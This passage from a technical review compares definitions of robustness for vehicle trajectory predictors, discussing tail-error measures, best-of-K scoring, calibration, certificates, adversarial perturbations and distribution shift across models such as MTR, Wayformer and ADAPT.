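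*Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (Park, Surana and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of measure: the mean error on the 1 per cent of cases that a pretrained model found hardest, and the 99.9 per cent quantile of each model's own errors. These are its results for QCNet on Waymo data.

| Training | Fixed hardest 1% | Own 99.9% quantile | Mean minFDE_6 |
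|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.81 m | 8.42 m | 0.654 m |
| Hard scenes sampled more often | 4.30 m | 8.01 m | 0.668 m |
| Only the output stage retrained, on balanced data | 4.45 m | 8.42 m | 0.645 m |
| New variants of failed scenes | 3.43 m | 6.05 m | 0.558 m |

In the third row, the model improved on the cases chosen in advance, but the quantile of its own errors did not change. Either other cases replaced them among the worst, or the improvement did not extend to the most extreme errors. A developer who tracked only the fixed set would have reported progress on rare scenes.

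The method in the last row, from Park and colleagues, finds scenes where the current model fails and uses a traffic simulator to create variants of them. In the variants, the badly predicted agents stay close to their recorded paths, while the others move more freely. The method improved the mean and both tail measures, probably because the model trained on new examples instead of the same few scenes repeatedly.

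Rao and colleagues scored five models on their own worst scenes in nuScenes, with five predicted paths and a six-second forecast.

| Model | Mean minADE_5 | Worst 1%, minADE_5 | Mean minFDE_5 | Worst 1%, minFDE_5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 1.15 m | 7.84 m | 2.61 m | 21.69 m |
| SAIL | 1.18 m | 6.84 m | 2.42 m | 17.21 m |
| LAformer | 1.19 m | 8.19 m | 2.42 m | 19.03 m |
| Q-EANet | 1.20 m | 7.55 m | 2.45 m | 18.78 m |
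| PGP | 1.28 m | 8.86 m | 2.52 m | 21.92 m |

MTR has the lowest mean minADE_5 but ranks third when each model is scored on its worst 1 per cent of cases. SAIL and LAformer have the same mean final error, but LAformer's is 1.8 m larger in the worst cases. All the models do poorly in these cases, where even SAIL's best predicted path ends 17 m from the true endpoint.

Rao and colleagues ranked scenes by error, by collision risk (calculated from the time to collision), and by how abruptly the agent moves. The top 5 per cent under each ranking had few scenes in common. The overlap, measured as the number of scenes in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was 1.4 per cent for error and risk, 4.8 per cent for error and abruptness, and 5.7 per cent for risk and abruptness.

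They note that the overlap shrinks as the sets get smaller, and conclude that the rankings diverge in the extreme tail. But the overlap between two random sets would also shrink, from an expected 11.1 per cent for the top 20 per cent to 2.6 per cent for the top 5 per cent. The measured overlap between the error and risk rankings was 10.7 per cent for the top 20 per cent and 1.4 per cent for the top 5 per cent, so the two rankings seem practically unrelated at the first threshold and overlap less than chance at the second. A model tuned to reduce its largest errors may therefore not improve at all in the most dangerous scenes.

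Research on planners supports the same conclusion. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, asked annotators whether a planned path added a danger that the human driver's path did not have. In 151 difficult scenes, the planner closest to the human paths, with an ADE of 2.44 m, added a danger 65 per cent of the time. The planner furthest from the human paths, with an ADE of 2.62 m, added one 51 per cent of the time. This shows that small differences in displacement are a poor guide to safety, but with only three planners and such similar errors, it does not show that accuracy is harmful.

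Sun and colleagues argue that a good test should identify the same scenes as hard for different planners. Between two planners, the tenth of scenes with the worst ADE overlapped by 56 per cent, and the scenes with an added danger overlapped by 73 per cent. They count the higher overlap in favour of their own measure. However, the dangerous scenes make up more than half of the total, so two random sets of that size would overlap by about 40 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for two random tenths.

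### What best-of-K scoring hides

Most of the errors above are measured on the best of several predicted paths, so a predictor can look robust while ignoring its input. Suppose a car could end up anywhere from 0 to 30 m ahead in three seconds, and a predictor always outputs the same six endpoints, at 2.5, 7.5, 12.5, 17.5, 22.5 and 27.5 m. Its minFDE_6 is never above 2.5 m. For the braking car, which ends at 21 m, its error is 1.5 m, compared with 9 m for the constant-velocity formula.

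This predictor does not use its input, so no perturbation can affect it. With 30 evenly spaced endpoints, its error would never exceed 0.5 m. For this reason, *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) warns that minADE and minFDE become more biased as K grows.

Training on the best path also distorts the probabilities a model learns. Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, prove that the learned density is approximately the square root of the true one, rescaled to add up to one. If 90 per cent of cars go straight and 10 per cent turn, and the two outcomes cover equally large areas, the model will learn probabilities of about 75 and 25 per cent. Overestimating the probability of rare manoeuvres helps the model's best-of-K score but could make a planner brake for turns that seldom happen.

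Under a shift, the paths may stay good while their probabilities become unreliable. The results from *ControlledShifts* contain evidence of this. Subtracting minFDE_6 from Brier-minFDE leaves the average of (1 − p)², the penalty for giving the best path a low probability p. In the crowding shift it changed as follows:

| Model | Familiar scenes | Withheld scenes |
|---|---|---|
| SceneTransformer | 0.453 | 0.570 |
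| Wayformer | 0.475 | 0.542 |
| MTR | 0.516 | 0.625 |
| AutoBot | 0.694 | 0.694 |

If p were the same in every scene, MTR's figures would imply that p fell from 28 to 21 per cent. AutoBot's penalty is 0.694 or 0.695 in all four splits, which cover both familiar and withheld scenes. This matches (1 − 1/6)², or 0.694, so AutoBot seems to have given each of its six paths the same probability everywhere. It came second on quality over the three shifts, although a planner could not use equal probabilities to tell which path was likely.

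Brier-minFDE changes little when the probability p assigned to the closest predicted trajectory falls, because its penalty can never exceed 1, while final errors run to several metres. Wang and colleagues describe a version of minADE that instead adds the negative logarithm of p, up to a limit. If p falls from 90 to 5 per cent, the Brier penalty rises from 0.01 to 0.90 and the logarithmic penalty from 0.1 to 3.0.

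Other measures test the probabilities on their own. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) uses the expected calibration error, which groups forecasts by their stated probability and compares that probability with how often the forecasts came true. The model described earlier gives a car at an unmarked junction a 90 per cent chance of stopping. Its calibration error is 10 percentage points in a country where every such car stops and 90 in a country where none does. minFDE_2 does not reflect this difference.

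A simpler remedy is to score only the most probable path, as *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* does. This penalises a model that ranks its paths wrongly, but also one that correctly gives two manoeuvres almost equal chances. It can also change which of two models scores better, as it did with QCNet and EP-Q on the Waymo data.

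## Which definitions imply one another and which conflict

Testing a predictor under every definition of robustness takes a lot of work. A few results under one definition guarantee results under another, which can reduce that work, but only under conditions that published claims often omit. Some definitions also conflict, so a change that improves a predictor under one makes it worse under another.

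### From a worst-case bound to average noise

Suppose that a predictor's error in a scene never exceeds B for any perturbation in a set S. Its average error under noise n cannot exceed B either, provided that the noise always stays within S and the tester uses the same score and the same ground truth:

if D(f(X + d), Y) ≤ B for every d in S, and n always lies in S, then E[D(f(X + n), Y)] ≤ B

The converse fails, because a small average can hide a few very harmful perturbations.

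A guarantee for bounded errors does not fully cover Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit and so sometimes exceeds any bound. For example, a three-second constant-velocity forecast from two positions one second apart moves by at most 1.4 m if each position is off by up to 0.2 m. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m keeps both errors within 0.2 m about 91 per cent of the time. In the other 9 per cent, the forecast may move by more than 1.4 m.

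The guarantee covers far fewer tracks when the history is longer. In a five-second track with fifty positions, the same noise leaves every position within the 0.2 m limit only about 10 per cent of the time, even if the errors are only along the road. A tester would need a limit of about 0.33 m per position to cover 95 per cent of the tracks.

The implication also requires a true bound on the worst-case error, which an attack does not provide. Random noise can still be used to check an attack. If noise within S causes a larger error in some scene than the attack did, the attack missed the worst case in that scene.

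### From a certificate to an attack

A certificate is a true bound, so no attack can break the certified property within the certified radius. The attack must target the same model, which for randomized smoothing means the smoothed one, and its perturbations must lie inside the certified set. Certificates usually limit the Euclidean norm of the whole perturbation, whereas attacks often limit each position separately. If an attack may move each of m coordinates by up to r, a certificate with radius R covers all its perturbations only if

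r√m ≤ R

The constant-velocity formula has a certified radius of 0.4 m for a tolerance of 2 m. With two positions along the road, this radius covers attacks that move each position by up to 0.28 m. An attack that moves each position by 0.3 m can shift the forecast by 2.1 m, which exceeds the tolerance. With fifty positions, the same radius would cover only 0.057 m per position.

A certificate that guarantees the error stays below the largest acceptable value within a given radius also rules out silent failures within that radius, regardless of the predictor's uncertainty score. But a certificate for shifted positions does not cover the deletion of an agent.

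### Irrelevant agents, noise and new roads

Indifference to irrelevant agents does not imply tolerance of noise. The constant-velocity formula ignores all other agents but magnifies errors in the target's track.

Tolerance of noise does not imply indifference either. A predictor could start from the target's latest position and assume the target will travel at the average speed of all the cars in the scene. With 20 cars and position noise of 0.2 m, its three-second forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.3 m, compared with 1.0 m for the constant-velocity formula, because averaging cancels most of the noise. But if ten of the cars are parked and the others travel at 10 m/s, it predicts 15 m of travel, and deleting the parked cars changes the forecast to 30 m.

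Indifference to irrelevant agents guarantees robustness to one narrow kind of distribution shift. If two towns differ only in the number of parked cars that influence nobody, a predictor that ignores such cars has the same error in both. Real towns also differ in their roads and drivers, and indifference does not guarantee robustness to those differences.

Ahmadi and colleagues nevertheless expected their causal model, CRiTIC, to do better in new places. They give the example of two cars that follow the same path to a junction, where one turns left. A model that had learned to predict one car's path from the other's would predict that both go the same way. Such correlations may change from place to place, so a model that relies on them less could lose less accuracy in a new one.

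They tested this on INTERACTION, a dataset recorded at 11 locations around the world. The test scenes came from different locations and different kinds of driving situation than the training scenes.

| Model | ADE, familiar | ADE, unfamiliar | FDE, familiar | FDE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.14 m | 0.42 m | 0.34 m | 1.07 m |
| CRiTIC | 0.19 m | 0.39 m | 0.51 m | 1.07 m |

Ahmadi and colleagues report that CRiTIC reduces the gap in ADE between familiar and unfamiliar scenes by up to 29 per cent, from MTR's 0.28 m to 0.20 m. More than half of that reduction comes from CRiTIC's larger error on familiar scenes. On unfamiliar scenes, its ADE was 3 cm lower than MTR's and its FDE was the same. This is weak evidence that ignoring irrelevant agents helps on new roads.

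### Noise as a distribution shift

Adding noise to every test scene creates a new population of scenes, Q, in which the input is X + n and the ground truth is still Y. The average error under noise is the out-of-distribution error R_Q(f_P) of a model trained on clean scenes. Noise tolerance is therefore a special case of robustness to distribution shift in which the tester knows exactly what changed.

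Researchers use "distribution shift" and "perturbation" in overlapping ways. QCNet makes larger errors without identity labels, which Xu and colleagues attribute to distribution shift, although the roads and drivers are unchanged. Hagenus and colleagues distinguish two purposes of perturbing data. "Complementing" perturbations add situations missing from the recordings, and "disruptive" ones simulate problems such as sensor noise.

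A test on another dataset can also unintentionally test robustness to noise. Yao and colleagues suspect this happened in their transfer from Waymo to Argoverse 2, and they suggest controlled experiments with known noise levels to check.

In tests by Salehi and colleagues, retraining DeMo++ on noisy tracks removed about nine tenths of the increase in minFDE_6 caused by noise at the 2 m level. Most of the increase therefore came from the model's unfamiliarity with noisy tracks, which still contained most of the information it needed.

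Retraining may not have made the model more robust, because noisy tracks are arguably now part of its training distribution. Its low error on them would then be ordinary generalisation in Freiesleben and Grote's sense, and clean tracks would be the unfamiliar case. The model trained with headings that were always wrong by 90 degrees, for example, may have learned only to undo that one fault.

The definition of robustness as average error under noise does not refer to training. A vehicle needs good forecasts from the tracks its sensors produce, regardless of how the model learned to make them. The retrained models also handled 5 m noise, which was beyond their training range.

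The retrained model is more robust in the sense that matters to a developer who knows what errors the vehicle's sensors make. Showing that it tolerates noise more broadly requires a test with a kind of error absent from its training data, not just larger errors of the same kind. Da Silva Martins and colleagues came closer to such a test when they trained pedestrian models on Gaussian noise and found smaller prediction errors on the output of a real tracker.

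### Steady forecasts and late braking

The noise studies mostly report averages over whole datasets, which can hide a slower response to braking. If a car was travelling at 10 m/s until its driver began braking at 2 m/s² one second ago, and the braking continues, the car will travel another 15 m in the next three seconds. A constant-velocity prediction from its exact current speed, 8 m/s, gives 24 m, which is 9 m too far. The table shows how much the error grows when the predictor has to estimate the speed from past positions.

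| How the predictor estimates speed | Standard deviation from 0.2 m noise | Extra error from the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Two positions, 0.1 s apart | 8.6 m | 0.3 m |
| Two positions, 1 s apart | 1.0 m | 3.0 m |
| Line fitted through 5 s of positions | 0.11 m | 6.5 m |

The method that suppresses noise best is also the slowest to react. A better filter, such as one that also estimates acceleration, can improve this tradeoff but not eliminate it.

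Suppose instead that the driver began braking half a second ago. The car is now 0.25 m behind where it would have been at a steady speed, and its earlier positions differ by less. Three seconds later, it will be 12.25 m behind. If a developer requires that shifting each observed position by up to 0.25 m move the forecast by no more than 1 m, the forecasts for the braking car and the steady car can be at most 1 m apart. Their errors must add up to at least 11.25 m, so at least one forecast is off by more than 5.6 m.

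This holds for any predictor, including a neural network, that uses only past positions and outputs one path. A model that outputs two paths could include both outcomes, but if its probabilities must also stay stable, they could hardly differ between the two cars. A predictor could use other evidence, such as brake lights or a red traffic light, to distinguish the cases.

Training a model to be stable can make it ignore its input. Cao and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that completes images of handwritten digits from the top left quarter. When they added adversarial noise to that quarter during training, the network drew the same digit whatever the quarter contained. Random noise also weakened the output's dependence on the quarter, but less. This is one reason their method for trajectory predictors, RobustTraj, also trains on clean scenes.

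### Smaller changes with larger errors

A predictor can also become more stable and less accurate at the same time. Jost and colleagues tested LAformer on noisy input, with and without their component that limits information from neighbouring agents. At the higher of two noise levels, the component reduced the mean absolute change in minADE_10 from 2.06 to 0.71 per cent of the original error.

However, the component also raised the clean error from 0.948 to 0.985 m. The mean error cannot change by more than the mean absolute change, so the error under noise was at most 0.968 m without the component and at least 0.978 m with it. The original LAformer therefore remained more accurate under noise, although the modified one was more robust by the published measure.

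Jost and colleagues ran their noise tests on LAformer and QEANet and their deletion tests on MTR and EDA. Their results therefore cannot show whether a model that tolerates noise also tends to ignore irrelevant agents.

### Four models under two definitions

The benchmark *STEP* compares the same models under two definitions, robustness to a change of dataset and robustness to deliberate perturbation. It trains ADAPT, Wayformer, AutoBot and FJMP on Argoverse 2 and tests them on scenes from rounD, a dataset of German roundabouts. In these scenes, a driver about to enter a roundabout either yields to a vehicle already inside or goes first. For comparison, *STEP* also trains each model on other scenes from rounD.

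They then attacked the versions trained on rounD with Schumann and colleagues' method, which constrains a car's future as well as its past. FJMP's data processing blocks the gradients this attack needs, so they tested FJMP on attacks designed for the other models.

The table gives minADE_6. The last column is for attacks of up to 1 m on the versions trained on rounD.

| Model | Argoverse 2, trained there | rounD, trained on Argoverse 2 | rounD, trained there | rounD, under attack |
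|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.73 m | 3.06 m | 1.74 m | 2.32 m |
| Wayformer | 0.83 m | 3.21 m | 1.36 m | 10.23 m |
| AutoBot | 2.32 m | 5.00 m | 1.65 m | 14.49 m |
| FJMP | 0.77 m | 5.81 m | 2.02 m | 12.5–12.7 m |

ADAPT had the lowest minADE_6 on the unfamiliar roundabouts, and its error under attack was 1.34 times its clean value, compared with 7.5 times for Wayformer and 8.8 times for AutoBot. *STEP* suggests that something in ADAPT's design makes it more robust in general. But ADAPT's lead on the roundabouts was small, and Wayformer had a lower miss rate there, at 62 per cent against ADAPT's 69 per cent.

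Whether the models most robust to attack are also the most robust to shift depends on how one measures the shift. The transfer penalty is 76 per cent for ADAPT, 136 per cent for Wayformer and 204 per cent for AutoBot, which ranks them in the same order as under attack. Comparing each model's error on rounD with its error on Argoverse 2 reverses the order, because AutoBot's error grows 2.2 times, Wayformer's 3.9 times and ADAPT's 4.2 times. AutoBot does well on this measure mainly because its average error on Argoverse 2 was already high. On final error, AutoBot and ADAPT are about level.

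AutoBot's error under attack is also puzzling. It was 14.5 m whether the attack allowed perturbations of 0.25 m or 1 m, although larger perturbations should do more damage. It was also 14.5 m under attacks designed for ADAPT, even though those attacks hardly affected ADAPT itself. *STEP* interprets this as a sign that an attacker does not need to know which model a vehicle uses.

Alternatively, all the perturbed tracks may share some change that increases these models' errors, whatever the attack's objective. The attack rebuilds each track from accelerations and curvatures and smooths it. *STEP* suggests this process as a reason why ADAPT sometimes did slightly better on perturbed tracks. If the rebuilding also caused the large errors, the last column would mostly measure a distribution shift. Rebuilding the tracks without attacking them would settle this, but the published comparison uses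 only the untouched tracks as its reference.

Brief further training on rounD gives clearer evidence that a model can gain one kind of robustness without the other. It cut the Argoverse 2-trained Wayformer's error on clean roundabout scenes from 3.21 to 1.27 m, slightly below the error of the version trained only on rounD. But the model's error on tracks perturbed by up to 1 m to attack Wayformer rose from 8.3 to 9.6 m. AutoBot and FJMP also improved on clean tracks and got worse on perturbed ones, while ADAPT improved on both.

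The models also remained good at predicting whether the driver would yield. After training only on Argoverse 2, their AUROC for this decision on rounD was 97 to 98 per cent, compared with 97 to 99 per cent after training on rounD. Their predicted paths, however, were off by 3 to 6 m on average. They were therefore robust to the change of dataset in ranking drivers by how likely they were to yield, but not in predicting exact positions.

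This evidence covers four models and one pair of datasets, with only three models tested under direct attacks. Two rankings of three models would agree by chance one time in six. *STEP* trained each model nine times on different parts of Argoverse 2 and found that results can vary widely between runs, especially for AutoBot. However, it gives only one value per model for the roundabout and attack tests. In the later smoothing study from the same group, ADAPT lost much more accuracy under attack on left turns than on roundabouts, so its robustness may not extend to every manoeuvre.

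### Does adversarial training help in a new city?

The main tests of RobustTraj used a single dataset, so they don't show whether adversarial training also helps in unfamiliar traffic. *STEP* provides evidence only for the reverse, that training on more varied traffic may help against attacks. The three models that lost the most accuracy under attack lost less after training on the larger and more varied Argoverse 2.

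Adversarial training might or might not improve a model's predictions in a new city. It may stop the model from relying on tiny details of the tracks, which could differ between cities. But shifting positions by half a metre doesn't expose the model to roundabouts or different right-of-way rules. The training could also make the model rely more on its map, which would help only if the new map resembles the old one. One could test this directly by training the same model on Boston data with and without attacks, then comparing the two versions on clean scenes from Pittsburgh.

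There is better evidence that protection against attacks can make driving safer during an attack. When Cao and colleagues connected their model to a planner, the attacks no longer caused the collisions and off-road driving that they had caused with the ordinary model. A smaller prediction error alone does not guarantee this improvement.

### A simple formula and a neural network compared

The next table applies each definition to the constant-velocity formula and to Wayformer, which takes surrounding agents into account. The calculated entries use a three-second forecast from positions one second apart. Wayformer's measured entries come from *STEP* and the deletion tests by Roelofs and colleagues, and the formula's driving score comes from Tran and colleagues. "Unknown" means none of these three studies measured the property.

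| Definition | Constant-velocity formula | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of noise | Calculated: standard deviation of 1.0 m with 0.2 m noise | Unknown |
| Worst-case error | Calculated: forecast moves by up to 1.4 m with shifts of 0.2 m | Measured: minADE_6 rises from 1.36 to 10.2 m with shifts of up to 0.25 m, and the true worst case may be higher |
| Certified radius | Calculated: 0.4 m for a tolerance of 2 m | Unknown |
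| Ignoring irrelevant agents | Calculated: no change | Measured: mean absolute change of 26% of the original error |
| Responding to relevant agents | Calculated: causal error of 9.2 m for the pedestrian who steps into the road | Unknown: forecasts change, but nobody knows by how much they should |
| Distribution shift | Calculated: transfer penalty of zero | Measured: penalty of 136% from Argoverse 2 to rounD |
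| Warning of failure | Unknown: the formula has no uncertainty score of its own | Unknown |
| Driving quality | Measured: score of 0.753, the best of eight predictors in real-time simulated traffic | Unknown |

The formula does well in many rows because it uses so little of the scene that few changes can affect it. It still places the gently braking car 9 m too far ahead. The entries come from different scenes and use different scores, so the 1.4 m and the 10.2 m do not show how much more vulnerable Wayformer is.

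Li, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* that learned predictors sometimes do worse than simple rule-based ones in unfamiliar scenes. They trained another network to choose between a learned and a rule-based predictor for each scene. The combination did better than either predictor alone on a dataset not used in training, especially for long forecasts. But the selecting network was also trained on familiar scenes, so it may choose the wrong predictor in a new city.
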